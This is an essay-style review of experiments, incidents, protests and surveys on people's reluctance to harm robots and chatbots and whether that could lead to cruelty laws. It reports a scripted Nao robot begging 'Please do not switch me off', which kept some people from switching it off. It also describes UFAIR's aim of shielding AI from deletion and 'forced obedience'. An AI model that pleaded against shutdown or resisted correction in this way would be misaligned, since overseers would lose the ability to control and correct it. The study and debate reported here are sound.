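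Pressure alone can't explain why everyone in Eindhoven obeyed and almost everyone in Geneva refused, because Darling and Gassert also kept insisting. The Geneva participants had spent most of an hour with a robot dinosaur that had a name and a hat, and the only reason they were given to smash it was a silly story. The Eindhoven students had known a crawling circuit board for three minutes, and a scientist told them that the study required them to kill it. Any of these differences might account for the result, and so might the presence of other people who were refusing.

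### Hesitation without refusal

Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues (2007), in *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!*, timed how long people hesitated when they had to switch off a robot. Participants first played the code-breaking game Mastermind with the help of the robot, a talking iCat with a cat's face. According to IEEE Spectrum, the researchers varied how intelligent and how agreeable the robot was. People took an average of 34.5 seconds to switch off a robot that was both intelligent and agreeable, compared with 11.8 seconds for one that was neither.

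Everyone eventually switched the robot off, even though it begged for its life, according to Popular Science's *Humans have a hard time ‘killing’ robots*. The robot's manner tripled the delay but led to no refusals. Bartneck told the magazine that people hesitate because they see robots as somewhat alive, especially if switching one off would erase its memory or personality. But the delay is hard to interpret, because someone who waits half a minute may be feeling guilty, wondering whether the instruction is a trick, or waiting to hear what the robot will say next.

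After the Geneva workshop, Darling and two colleagues at MIT, Palash Nandy and Cynthia Breazeal, tested whether people's hesitation depends on the robot itself. They asked people to strike a small toy robot, which they introduced to some participants with a name and a story. Those participants took longer to strike it. *Understanding the neural mechanisms of empathy toward robots to shape future applications*, a review of this research, cites the experiment as evidence that empathic concern for robots makes people more hesitant to hit them. The measure was again a delay in doing something on request. Everyone was given the same toy, so the extra delay came from what people had heard about it. This helps explain the hesitation at the Geneva workshop, where participants had named the robots themselves.

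### A robot that asks to stay on

Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot’s social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching*, let people choose whether to switch off a robot instead of ordering them to do it. The 85 participants, nearly all students, each spent about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot, planning a week's activities and answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. An experimenter in another room secretly controlled the conversation. With some participants the robot was chatty and claimed to have once eaten a pizza as big as itself, while with others it kept to the task. A voice from a loudspeaker then told participants they could switch the robot off if they liked. With about half of them, the robot cried out, "Please do not switch me off!" and said it was scared that it would not get light again.

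Thirteen of the 43 people who heard the protest left the robot on, compared with one of the 42 who did not hear it. The researchers had assigned people to the groups at random, so the protest very probably caused the difference, although with groups of this size its true effect could plausibly be anywhere between about 13 and 42 percentage points. Whether the robot had been chatty or businesslike did not significantly affect the decision.

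This is the best evidence from a physical robot that a machine's behaviour can stop people from doing something to it, rather than just slow them down. The participants' explanations also fit the idea that they were responding to apparent feelings. The 14 who left the robot on could give more than one reason. Eight said they felt sorry for it, and six said they did not want to act against its will. Some reasons had nothing to do with sympathy, as three people said they had a free choice and two were afraid of doing something wrong. But 30 of the 43 people who heard the robot beg switched it off anyway, with nobody in the room to urge them on. Switching off a robot does not damage it, so even people who thought that Nao had feelings might not have regarded this as cruelty.

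The protest also slowed down those who did switch the robot off, from just under five seconds on average with a silent robot to ten with a protesting one. Unexpectedly, the delay was longest when the protesting robot had been businesslike beforehand, at about 14 seconds, compared with six when it had been chatty. Horstmann and colleagues think that a sudden outburst from a machine that had shown no feelings confused people, who needed time to make sense of it. The times exclude the people whom the plea affected most, those who left the robot on.

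If the delay came mostly from surprise, it may not last. None of the participants had ever switched off a Nao. The protest delayed people who were keen on technology but had little effect on the time taken by people with strongly negative attitudes to robots. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that the enthusiasts were curious about what the robot would do next. If Heyselaar is right that people respond socially to technology only while it is new, the delay would fade as people got used to the robot. Horstmann and colleagues propose studying people who switch off a robot at the end of every interaction. Someone who has heard the same plea every night for a year might take little notice of it.

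People liked the chatty version of the robot better and so felt more stress after the decision, but liking it did not make them wait longer. Hearing the robot plead did change what they did. This slightly weakens the case for a forecast that rests on attachment. However, ten minutes is a short time to grow attached to a robot, and a law would concern robots that people had lived with for years.

### Watching someone else do the harm

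A cruelty law restrains other people. A person's feelings about harm done by others are therefore more relevant to the third link of the forecast, a public demand for protection, than how slowly that person presses a button to harm a machine.

Astrid Rosenthal-von der Pütten and colleagues showed people a video of somebody torturing a Pleo. According to Horstmann and colleagues, viewers became more physiologically aroused and expressed concern for the dinosaur. A further study used brain scans to compare people's responses to violence against the Pleo and violence against a human. Horstmann and colleagues emphasise that both produced similar patterns of activity in limbic structures, parts of the brain involved in emotion. Chin, Haring and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy-related individual differences in brain responses to robot and human pain*, emphasise that the responses differed. Both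 descriptions can be right, because the same regions may respond in both cases but more strongly when the victim is human.

Later brain research has not settled how large the difference is. In *Measuring empathy for human and robot hand pain using electroencephalography*, Suzuki, Galli and colleagues (2015) recorded electrical brain activity in 15 adults looking at pictures of human and robot hands, some in painful situations such as a knife cutting a finger. One part of the brain's response was larger for painful pictures of both kinds of hand. A slightly earlier part increased only for painful pictures of human hands, but the difference between the two kinds of hand fell just short of statistical significance.

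Chin and colleagues had 39 adults look at human and robot faces, some with a needle piercing them, while an optical sensor tracked blood flow in the front of the brain. They found no significant difference between the blood flow responses to human and robot pain, although participants rated the two kinds of pain differently. With only 39 participants, the blood flow result is weak evidence that the brain responds to both in the same way.

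In a preliminary survey for the same project, 63 people named what each face was feeling, and "pain" was the most common word for robots with a needle in the face, as it was for humans. The researchers had asked for a feeling, so the answers do not show that people believed the robots could feel. People can also say what a cartoon mouse is feeling without believing the mouse is real. All these studies measured feelings or the activity that goes with them, and none gave people a chance to do anything about the harm.

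In *The morality of abusing a robot*, Bartneck and Keijsers (2020) showed participants 16 video clips of violent and abusive behaviour, with identical acts against a human and against a robot, and found no significant difference in how moral people thought the abuse was. In the Milgram-style experiment, by contrast, people went further with a robot than Milgram's participants had gone with a man. People can condemn an act on a screen and still commit it when a scientist asks them to, and legislators hear much more from people who condemn such acts than from people who commit them.

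*Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025), the largest of these studies of abuse, compared robots of different shapes. The researchers randomly assigned 201 people, recruited online and aged 44 on average, to watch one of three videos of about 35 seconds. In one, somebody breaks the legs off a six-legged "spider" robot one at a time. In another, people kick and push a two-legged robot so that it keeps falling over. In the third, people hit, shove and taunt a robot made by Unitree. Software analysed the viewers' faces through their webcams for signs of anger, and the viewers then rated their own feelings.

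Viewers reported more anger about the two-legged robot (4.19 on average) and the Unitree (4.12) than about the spider (3.04). The two-legged robot also produced the most guilt, and only it produced much anger in viewers' facial expressions. Yang and colleagues had wondered whether these reactions would be weakened by the uncanny valley, the hypothesis that people find a robot repellent when it looks nearly but not quite human. Viewers found the two-legged robot the eeriest of the three, but they were no less angry on its behalf.

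But the videos differ in more than the robot's shape. Breaking off a leg is a different act from kicking or taunting, and a robot that struggles to its feet only to be knocked down again looks more like a victim of bullying than one being taken apart. Yang and colleagues also call the Unitree a humanoid when describing their method, but animal-like and four-legged when describing what viewers wrote, so it is hard to say which shape viewers were reacting to. The study gives good evidence that viewers feel differently about different cases of robot abuse, but it can't show how much of the difference is due to the robots' looks.

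### Harming a chatbot for money

A chatbot has no body, so any reluctance to harm one must come from what it writes and what people imagine behind it. In *Reluctance to Harm AI*, Allen and Caviola had 394 online participants play a three-round game with ChatGPT-4. In each round, participants could "harm" the system for a small payment or refrain and forgo the money. The system described its pain at length and pleaded for it to stop if they chose harm, and expressed gratitude and relief if they refrained.

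Participants chose harm in an average of 1.8 of the three rounds, turning down the money about 40% of the time. Most maintained throughout that AI systems cannot really feel or suffer. In a later version of the work, *Moral Concern for AI*, 498 Americans played with the newer GPT-4o. They chose harm in an average of 1.4 rounds, turning down the money slightly more than half the time, and became less willing to do harm as the game went on.

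These figures are averages over rounds, so they don't show how many people refused altogether. An average of 1.8 could mean that 60% of participants took the money every time and 40% never did, which would suggest that a large minority firmly objects. It could also mean that nearly everyone did some harm and then stopped, perhaps after reading the reply, which would suggest a widespread unease that people act on only some of the time. Neither model is current any longer, and the drop from 1.8 to 1.4 doesn't show that people are kinder to newer models, because participants were recruited separately for the two versions and the groups may have differed in other ways.

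The game measured what people did, and unlike the experiments with robots, it required them to give up money to avoid doing harm. The amount was only a few cents, so someone might have given it up just to avoid reading an unpleasant paragraph, or to avoid looking callous to the researchers, who had labelled one of the options as harm. In the later version, though, people who scored higher on measures of selfishness and psychopathy were more willing to harm the system, and women and older people were less willing. This pattern suggests that the choice engaged some of the same dispositions that affect how people treat one another. It doesn't show that harming a chatbot changes those dispositions, which the argument about spillover requires.

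### Appearance and speech

Horstmann and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that speech can restrain people. They kept the robot's body the same and changed only whether it protested, and the number of people who spared it rose from one to 13. The chatbot game shows that people can hold back even when the machine has no body. Appearance and movement can also arouse protective feelings without speech. The Pleo only whimpered, and the robot dog Spot does not talk, yet videos of it being kicked caused anger online. But everyone in the Milgram-style experiment gave the robot the maximum shock, even though it had an expressive face and begged in plain words.

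Judgments about imaginary machines suggest that both body and behaviour matter. In an online experiment, 1,163 participants read descriptions of AI systems that varied in 11 features and said how wrong it would be to harm each system. Every feature made harm seem more wrong. A humanlike physical body had one of the largest effects, and so did several kinds of considerate behaviour, including expressing emotion, recognising it in others and cooperating. A machine can show most of these behaviours through language alone.

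*Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) also found that people do not need a humanlike body to credit a machine with some mental ability. Participants saw short descriptions and pictures of 14 AI systems, along with people, animals or objects for comparison, and rated each for qualities such as mental agency (the ability to plan and act) and the capacity to have experiences. They gave every AI system more mental agency than an inanimate object. Cicero, a program Meta built to play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, scored highest among the AI systems. But people may credit a program with a great deal of agency and still doubt that anything can hurt it.

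None of these experiments compares looks with speech directly by giving the same plea to a humanoid robot, a plain loudspeaker and a text window. Looks and speech plausibly work at different moments. A face or a stumble affects anyone watching, including millions of people who see a video. A plea tells the person about to harm the machine what the harm would mean to it, and many of those who spared Nao mentioned this afterwards. If so, appearance would do more to provoke public outrage, and speech more to hold back the individual user.

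This would matter in deciding which machines a law should cover. Darling's proposed definition covers embodied machines, which are the ones that attract viewers on video, whereas people normally mistreat a chatbot in private, where nobody else is upset by it.

### From restraint to a law

Immediately after the hatchet fell in Geneva, Darling and Gassert asked their guests whether the law should protect robots from abuse. Most said no and thought the idea completely ridiculous. Yet they had just refused to hit a toy, covered their eyes as it "died" and admitted to feeling uncomfortable about mistreating it, though everyone agreed that it was an unfeeling machine. The second link of the forecast, discomfort at harming the machine, held strongly in this group, but for most of them it did not lead to the third, support for legal protection.

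Darling compares the guests' response to the early days of the animal protection movement in the West, when people agreed that cruelty felt wrong but were reluctant to make laws against it. Her comparison suggests that the guests' view was at an early stage rather than settled. This is reasonable, but a movement that failed would have looked the same at the start. The guests were also judging toys that almost nobody owned, and they might answer differently if half the households in the country had one.

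Yang and colleagues studied people who had no previous contact with the robots they saw, and some of them were much more willing to consider protecting robots. The participants wrote about whether the robots' treatment was acceptable and what protection robots should have, and their arguments differed depending on the robot.

People who had watched the spider lose its legs mostly discussed property. Many thought existing law was sufficient, and one wrote that robots already have protection: "It's called 'property law'." Others wanted rules for the sake of humans, because they feared that mistreating a robot teaches people to depersonalize living beings. Those who had seen the two-legged robot were more likely to say that special laws might become necessary if the technology advances. They tended to divide responsibility among individuals, manufacturers and the government. The Unitree robot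 split opinion most sharply. Some people found the idea of protecting it absurd, and one argued that a toaster that resembles a human is still a toaster. Others compared its treatment to torturing an animal and wanted protection for it, including criminal action against abusers.

Of the experimental results, these answers come closest to showing people move from sympathy for robots to demanding laws to protect them. People supported such laws for some robots and rejected them for others. But Yang and colleagues report themes without counts, so the number of participants who supported criminal penalties is unknown. Participants also wrote their answers minutes after watching the abuse, when their feelings would have been strongest.

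The low stakes in many of these experiments make them weak tests of character, but this may matter less when the question is whether people would support a law against smashing robots. Refusing to harm a robot in an experiment can mean giving up a payment or the embarrassment of defying a scientist, whereas a law would require almost no sacrifice from most of its supporters, because they have no wish to smash a robot. Mild feelings might therefore be enough for people to agree to such a law, but probably not to campaign for it.

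The answer about property law deserves more attention than Yang and colleagues give it, because property law leaves owners free to break their own robots. In Geneva, the dinosaurs' owners were in the room and had given their permission, but the guests still refused. Most of the guests then said that the law should not intervene.

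## Attachment and abuse outside the laboratory

In most of those experiments, people had known the machine for less than an hour. Some people outside the laboratory have lived or worked with one for years. If attachment leads people to demand protection for machines, they are the most likely to do so.

Owners of Sony's AIBO are the usual example of attachment. Sony sold some 150,000 of the robot dogs before it stopped making them in 2006, according to Arizona Public Radio (2018). A Japanese company, A-Fun, repaired them, but it could get genuine parts only from other AIBOs, so owners donated dogs that were past repair. National Geographic's *In Japan, a Buddhist Funeral Service for Robot Dogs* reports that Nobuyuki Norimatsu, who runs A-Fun, came to regard these as organ donors and arranged funerals for them out of respect for the owners' feelings. The first was in January 2015, for 17 dogs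 at Kofukuji, a Buddhist temple east of Tokyo. A service for another 114 in April 2018 brought the total to about 800.

Owners sent letters giving the dogs' names and life stories. In one printed by the Philippine newspaper Inquirer, an owner described crying over the decision to say goodbye and asked the company to "help other AIBOs", extending the feeling to dogs the owner had never met. But the funerals also made it easier to take the dogs apart. *Japan's Robots*, an article on Nippon.com, explains that such ceremonies let an object's soul ascend to heaven so that its owner can dispose of it without lingering attachment. The priest told reporters that all things have a bit of soul, which gives a robot dog no better claim to protection than any other object. The 800 dogs are also only about half of one per cent of those Sony sold, and reporters had little reason to visit owners who had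 left a broken AIBO in a cupboard.

People can also grow fond of a machine that nobody designed to be lovable. For *The Quiet Professional*, Carpenter (2013) interviewed 23 American military bomb-disposal specialists about the remote-controlled robots they use to inspect and dismantle explosives. Several had named their robots. One sergeant used to coax a robot called Elly with "C'mon honey" while it worked on a bomb. A Navy team leader whose robot was destroyed in an explosion recalled being angry at losing the equipment and a little melancholy, because the "poor little fella" had "given its life to save you", but mostly happy that it was the robot and not his team. Carpenter later said that some soldiers reported holding a funeral for a robot (Business Insider, *Some Soldiers Are So Attached To Their Battle Robots They Hold Funerals*).

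None of this made the soldiers want to spare the robots. They told Carpenter that danger to a robot did not affect their decisions, and Elly's operator thought it much better to blow up a robot than a human being. He was sometimes reluctant to lose one, partly because he would have to learn the quirks of its replacement. The soldiers may have played down their feelings, because their profession prizes composure. In an interview with University of Washington Magazine, Carpenter worried that attachment to more lifelike robots could make operators hesitate. Still, these robots exist to face danger in place of people, and a rule against putting them in harm's way would make them useless to soldiers.

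### The protests over GPT-4o

Users of GPT-4o, a model behind the chatbot ChatGPT, went further than the dog owners or the soldiers and organised to make demands. OpenAI released the model in May 2024, then replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed it from the app for most users. Less than two weeks earlier, mourners in San Francisco had held a funeral for another company's model, Claude 3 Sonnet, with a ritual to resurrect it. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* says many of those mourners had been easy to dismiss as kooks. After GPT-4o's removal, people posted similar grief under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying users.

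The reprieve lasted six months. On 29 January 2026 the company announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that newer models offered a better personality and more control over tone. This time the protests failed. The main petition had 21,900 signatures a few days after the retirement, according to Government Technology's *How many people have signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o?*, and Change.org's topic page, *4o*, later showed 23,689 supporters. Free Press Journal reported that users also organised in China, where ChatGPT is blocked.

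The protesters fairly objected that the 0.1% was a poor measure of GPT-4o's popularity, because it was a share of some 800 million users, most of whom did not pay and so could not choose the model. But 0.1% of 800 million is 800,000 people a day, and the main petition attracted about one signature for every 34 of these users.

Many of the protesters were attached to the model. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English posts by 381 accounts on X over nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work. One user had named the chatbot Rui and wrote that without GPT-4o "he's not Rui". *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), a comparison of 150 posts from the same month, found emotional attachment in 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones. The gap between the two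 studies' figures for English posts about the same event suggests how much the results depend on which posts researchers choose and how they classify them.

It is less clear that the protesters wanted protection for the model. Lai found that posts complaining about a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as others to use the language of rights (27.7% against 14.9%), but not significantly more likely to express grief or betrayal. The rights were mostly those of users, one of whom wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to."

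*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) is the fullest record of what people asked for. Wu collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts, published between August 2025 and March 2026, and used a language model to classify them. Of the 27,560 posts that made a definite demand, 46% wanted OpenAI to explain its decisions or take responsibility for them, and 42% wanted access to GPT-4o. About 12% made claims about rights and welfare, but that category covers humans and users as well as AI systems, so probably fewer asked for something on the model's behalf. Wu has not yet tested how reliably the language model classified demands.

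It is hard to tell whether a demand to keep GPT-4o running is for the user's sake or the model's. The difference matters if a company stores a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, but never lets anyone use it again. This would at least keep the model from being lost, but it wouldn't help people who miss talking to it. Only 976 posts, 3.5% of those with demands, asked for long-term preservation in any form, and some of these wanted copies that people could run themselves.

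The organisers' own demands point the same way. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026), which appeared three days before the retirement, asked for renewed access, publication of the weights and a signed apology for deceiving and mocking users. It threatened a mass cancellation of subscriptions. It also called on the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, to investigate deception and unfair business practices. So attachment did lead to a demand for official action, but under laws that protect customers. The organisers described GPT-4o as a "cognitive prosthetic" for disabled users. When they condemned an OpenAI employee for writing that he hoped the model would die soon, they called this hostility to a distressed user. (They also claimed that Lai had established a neurological form of bereavement, although Lai studied only what people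 posted.)

A smaller petition, *Demand OpenAI Preserve Permanent Access to GPT-4o for Paid Subscribers*, with 1,196 signatures, argued that paying customers should be able to choose their model. Another, *Let Us Keep Our AI Companions*, proposed a subscription that would preserve users' relationships with their own chatbots. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some people gave up on petitions and built their own versions of GPT-4o.

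*Save GPT-4o*, which had 463 signatures, came closest to arguing for the model's own sake. It called the retirement "the silencing of a voice" and cited a promise by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, to preserve its models' weights and interview models before retiring them. But it also asked OpenAI to publish the weights. Anyone could then run a copy in private and torment it for as long as they liked, so someone who mainly worried that GPT-4o might suffer would have a strong reason to oppose publication.

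Users' affection for GPT-4o generally did not extend to its successor either. They called GPT-5 cold and arrogant, and one told OpenAI's chief executive that it was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Lai reproduces a post asking people not to hate GPT-5, on the grounds that OpenAI's greed was not its fault. But a cruelty law would have to protect machines that its supporters don't know or don't like, and there is little sign in these protests that users wanted that.

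### Attacks in public places

The best-known robot to have been attacked is hitchBOT, which two Canadian researchers built from a bucket and pool noodles to see whether strangers would help it travel. It could chat a little but could not move by itself, so it depended on drivers to pick it up. It crossed Canada in 2014 and later toured Germany and the Netherlands. In the summer of 2015 it set out across the United States, and after about two weeks somebody in Philadelphia stripped it, tore off its limbs and removed its head.

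Many people mourned hitchBOT after it was destroyed, but its makers said they did not want to press charges or find the culprits. The attack made news around the world partly because so many people had been kind to the robot before. Because one person is enough to destroy a robot, hitchBOT's journey is better evidence of how most strangers treated it than its destruction is.

In *Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots* (2015), Dražen Brščić and colleagues describe how children treated a humanoid robot as it moved around a Japanese shopping mall. Children persistently stood in its way. Some insulted it, and some punched or kicked it, even when it asked them to stop. The researchers built a statistical model of when abuse was likely and programmed the robot to move away beforehand, which reduced the abuse.

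Tatsuya Nomura and colleagues later interviewed children who had abused a robot in a mall. Most said they were curious about its reactions or enjoyed what they were doing, while regarding the robot as humanlike, and about half believed that it could perceive the abuse. This fits poorly with the forecast's second link, that seeing a mind in a machine makes people uncomfortable about harming it. Some of these children seem to have enjoyed the abuse partly because the robot appeared to have a mind. They were a selected group, since the interviews left out children who had not abused the robot. Children also torment insects and each other, and this has not shaped the law on either. But adults who want a cruelty law could cite the same behaviour as a reason for one.

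Attacks on driverless cars often have little to do with how lifelike the machine seems. In Chandler, Arizona, people attacked the cars of the robotaxi company Waymo about two dozen times in the two years after it began testing there in 2017. They threw rocks, tried to force cars off the road and threatened the people inside. In San Francisco, two of the six crash reports on driverless cars in early 2018 involved people slapping the cars or shouting at them. People there also turned against a security robot that they accused of harassing the homeless. A group in Los Angeles vandalised a Waymo in late 2025, possibly out of sympathy for a popular shop cat that one of the company's cars had reportedly killed in San Francisco shortly before.

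Someone who smashes a robotaxi may be attacking the company that owns it, much as English textile workers in the nineteenth century broke machines that threatened their jobs. A law against vandalism covers this without reference to cruelty. These incidents also made the news because they were unusual, and a list of them doesn't show how common such attacks are. Two dozen attacks in two years could mean widespread hostility or a handful of angry residents, depending on how often people encountered the cars and how many of the attacks were by the same people.

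### Distress as a defence and a sales technique

Delivery robots are easier to abuse than cars because a person can pick one up or lead it into traffic. Starship Technologies' small wheeled robots, which carry food and groceries, screech as a defence when somebody lifts them. The noise attracts attention like a car alarm, but it can also sound like a cry of distress and may make the person holding the robot feel that he is hurting something. Some researchers have proposed going further and designing robots that act as if they were in pain when people attack them.

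In an experiment by Horstmann and colleagues, a robot's plea led some people to leave it switched on, which suggests that a screech could make many adults put a robot down. It might fail with the children in the mall, since a robot that squeals gives a curious child the reaction he wants. A fair test would compare the screech with an equally loud buzzer, because otherwise nobody can tell whether people put the robot down out of sympathy or fear of being noticed.

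Marieke Wieringa, who studied reactions to robot distress at Radboud University in the Netherlands, warns that companies could exploit these reactions to make money. Her example is a virtual pet that shows distress when it is hungry and that its owner must pay to feed. A parent may well pay if the pet's hunger makes their child cry. Wieringa has called for rules on when machines may display emotion. Unlike a cruelty law, which restrains the public, such rules would restrain manufacturers. Without them, a cruelty law that covered neglect could legally require owners to look after a toy whose maker charges for its food.

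### Organised advocacy

The American Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Robots, founded in 1999, modelled its name on the country's best-known animal charity. It was mainly a website, which described the society as exactly as serious as robots are sentient. Its stated aim was to secure rights for artificially created sentient beings, so it would not have covered an AIBO, which is not sentient, however much its owner loved it.

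A more recent group, the United Foundation of AI Rights (UFAIR), makes demands on behalf of existing AI systems. Its founders are Michael Samadi, a Texas businessman, and Maya, a chatbot persona he talked to on ChatGPT. The Guardian reported in August 2025 that three humans and seven AIs led the group, and called it undeniably fringe. UFAIR wants to protect AI systems that might be conscious from deletion, denial and forced obedience, which goes much further than a ban on smashing robots. It does not claim that all AI systems are conscious.

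Attachment seems to have played a part in UFAIR's origins, since it grew out of one man's conversations with a chatbot. But its public case is based on the chance that the chatbot has experiences, as the animal charities' case is based on suffering. UFAIR's leadership, even counting its seven AIs, is tiny compared with the thousands who posted to keep GPT-4o. That larger group has so far campaigned for access to a product, and neither group has made preventing cruelty to lifelike robots its main cause.

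### Letting Claude end a conversation

In August 2025 Anthropic introduced a protection for its chatbot without a public campaign for one. It let two models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, end conversations in its consumer apps when a user was persistently abusive or kept demanding harmful material. Its examples included requests for sexual content involving minors and for information that would enable large-scale violence. Claude was to end a conversation only as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect it had failed, or when the user asked it to. Anthropic told Claude not to do so when people might be at immediate risk of harming themselves or others.

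Anthropic said it was highly uncertain whether Claude has any moral status, now or in the future, but that it was looking for easy ways to reduce possible risks to the model's welfare. In tests before release, Opus 4 had shown a strong preference against harmful tasks and what the company called a pattern of apparent distress with users who sought harmful content. It tended to end conversations with simulated users who kept pressing, when it was able to. This behavior is weak evidence of feeling, because Anthropic trains its models to avoid harmful tasks, and they learn from much human writing in which people object to abuse.

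The company's reasoning does not need strong evidence, though, because even a small chance of preventing suffering could justify a measure with almost no downside. A criminal offence is harder to justify this way because it leads to punishment, whereas Anthropic's measure only stops the user from sending more messages in the closed conversation. The user can start a new conversation at once, or edit an earlier message to continue along a different path.

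Anthropic acted because of doubt about what Claude is, not because users were fond of it. Its measure therefore fits DataEthics's prediction that unresolved doubt about machine experience will lead to protection somewhat better than it fits Darling's, which is about attachment. The measure also covers abuse in private chats, where a law would be hardest to enforce.

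## What protection the public says it would support

A legislature considering a cruelty law for machines would have to answer to enthusiasts and also to most voters, who have never owned a robot dog or signed a petition for a chatbot. In *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights*, Lima, Kim and colleagues (2020) asked members of the public about something close to Darling's proposal. They recruited 1,270 Americans through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. Participants rated their agreement with statements granting eleven different rights to future robots or AI programs, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

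On average, respondents rejected ten of the eleven rights. They were most opposed to a right to hold assets (−0.98) and a right to life (−0.96), and least opposed to free speech and copyright (both −0.39). Only protection from cruel treatment and punishment scored above zero, at 0.17. So people do treat a ban on cruelty differently from other robot rights, as Darling's forecast requires. But 0.17 is a small average. It would result if, for example, 45% of people had somewhat agreed, 28% had somewhat disagreed and the rest had taken neither side. Lima and colleagues call their respondents supportive, but it would be more accurate to say they were divided and leaned slightly in favour.

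The answers also depended on wording. Each statement came in one of three versions, chosen at random, and one version used the word "right", as in "Robots should have the right against cruel punishment or treatment." That version scored almost 0.4 standard deviations lower than the others, which very probably puts its average below neutral. Lima and colleagues conclude that people think cruelty to machines should not be accepted but do not see a right as a reasonable remedy. A cruelty law need not mention rights, but it would still restrict people, and the right to life became less popular when the statement spelled out what people would lose ("No one should be able to turn off or kill robots").

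Participants answered the questions, read a short set of cards correcting a common misconception about legal rights, and then answered again. The most effective cards described non-humans that already have legal personhood, such as New Zealand's Whanganui River. They raised support by an average of 0.41 across the eleven rights, and by 0.60 for the right to sue and be sued. Cards about women, slaves and children, whose rights the law has limited, raised it by only 0.13. Some of the increase may have come from people guessing what the researchers wanted, since the cards were all slanted the same way and the questions were similar both times. Lima and colleagues think this effect was small.

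None of the cards significantly changed opinions about cruelty. Support averaged 0.17, so it could have risen through nearly the whole upper half of the scale, though Lima and colleagues suggest it was already too high to rise much. A likelier reason is that the cards were about who can be a legal person, which hardly matters to someone deciding whether people should be allowed to torment a robot. If so, campaigners would gain little by pointing out that rivers and companies can be legal persons.

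Responses did not differ overall between statements about robots and statements about AI programs. This gives little support to Darling's definition, which would protect only machines with bodies, although people might answer differently after watching a video of a robot being kicked. The sample was more liberal than conservative. Lima and colleagues repeated the survey with 164 people chosen to match the American population by gender, age and region, and these participants ranked the rights in a similar order.

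### Protection with and without feeling

Lima and colleagues did not ask people to assume that the machines could feel. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked separately about AI that has subjective experience and AI that lacks it. By subjective experience they meant having a point of view of one's own from which one perceives things and has feelings such as pleasure and pain. In May 2024 they surveyed 825 American adults and 582 researchers who had published in leading AI journals or conferences. Only about 6% of the invited researchers took part, but the invitation did not reveal the exact topic, so they are unlikely to have joined because of an interest in machine consciousness.

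One question asked whether society should protect the welfare of various groups for their own sake. These are the shares that agreed, somewhat or strongly, among the 765 members of the public and 520 researchers who answered it:

| Whose welfare | Public | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 96% | 98% |
| Animals | 91% | 91% |
| The environment | 91% | 90% |
| Business corporations and organisations | 49% | 47% |
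| AI with subjective experience | 43% | 46% |
| AI without subjective experience | 22% | 12% |

The public's support for protecting AI doubles if the AI has subjective experience, and researchers' support nearly quadruples. Even then, AI gets less than half the support that animals get, and slightly less than companies, which feel nothing. People may have been thinking of the humans who own companies or work for them, but they evidently don't consider the capacity to feel either necessary or sufficient for deserving protection.

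The bottom row is the most relevant to attachment-driven protection. Only 22% of the public agreed and 53% disagreed, but the 22% is a poor estimate of support for such protection and could be too high or too low. The question differs from the forecast in two ways. It asks about AI in general, so respondents may have pictured a spam filter rather than a whimpering robot dinosaur. And the phrase "for their own sake" excludes the usual reasons for protecting machines that feel nothing. Someone who hates to see a robot dog beaten, or fears that the person beating it will become crueller, could disagree with the statement and still vote for a cruelty law.

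Respondents were also asked about AI that they were confident had subjective experience. About 48% of the public and 57% of the researchers agreed that such a system should have legal protection from harm and mistreatment, while 28% and 19% disagreed. Among the public, 55% thought people should care for it and protect it as they do their pets, but only 36% would let it have some civil and political rights. A much larger share of the public, 77%, wanted to hold it accountable for its actions.

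Few people think that such systems exist. The median member of the public put the chance that any AI had subjective experience in 2024 at 5%, and the chance that one would have it by 2034 at 30%. Dreksler and colleagues also asked how confident people would need to be before giving an AI at least some moral consideration, and the median answer was 67%. This weakens DataEthics's argument that unresolved doubt will eventually lead to robot rights, because a machine would have to seem more likely than not to feel before the typical respondent gave it moral consideration. However, a quarter of the public chose a threshold of 40% or lower, and a determined minority can sometimes get a law passed.

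### Bans and legal rights

The Sentience Institute, an American research group, has polled Americans about sentient AI since 2021 in its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. It has also published an op-ed called "We Need an AI Rights Movement". The institute's sympathies do not make its percentages wrong, but it chose the survey's statements, and people tend to agree with survey statements about subjects they have not thought about.

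*Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports the November and December 2024 wave of a survey, which sampled 1,099 adults who closely matched the census. In that wave, 66% supported a ban on developing sentient AI, up from 62% in 2023 and 58% in 2021. Only 17% believed that sentient AI already existed, and another 38% were not sure.

In 2023, 71% of respondents agreed that sentient AI deserve to be treated with respect, but only 38% supported giving them legal rights. Before the 2021 results came out, the Sentience Institute asked forecasters on the prediction website Metaculus to predict them. The median forecasts were that 15% of Americans would support legal rights for sentient AI and 24% would support banning such AI. The survey found 37% and 58%. Only about 30 people made each forecast, but their errors are a reason to doubt anyone who is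 confident, without data, that the public would find such proposals ridiculous.

Some people who support a ban on sentient AI may want to prevent it from suffering, but others are probably afraid of it, so support for a ban shouldn't be counted as sympathy for machines. In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, 59% of the public thought that AI with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without it. A ban also wouldn't protect the machines in Darling's forecast, since it would still be legal to make and smash a toy that whimpers without feeling anything.

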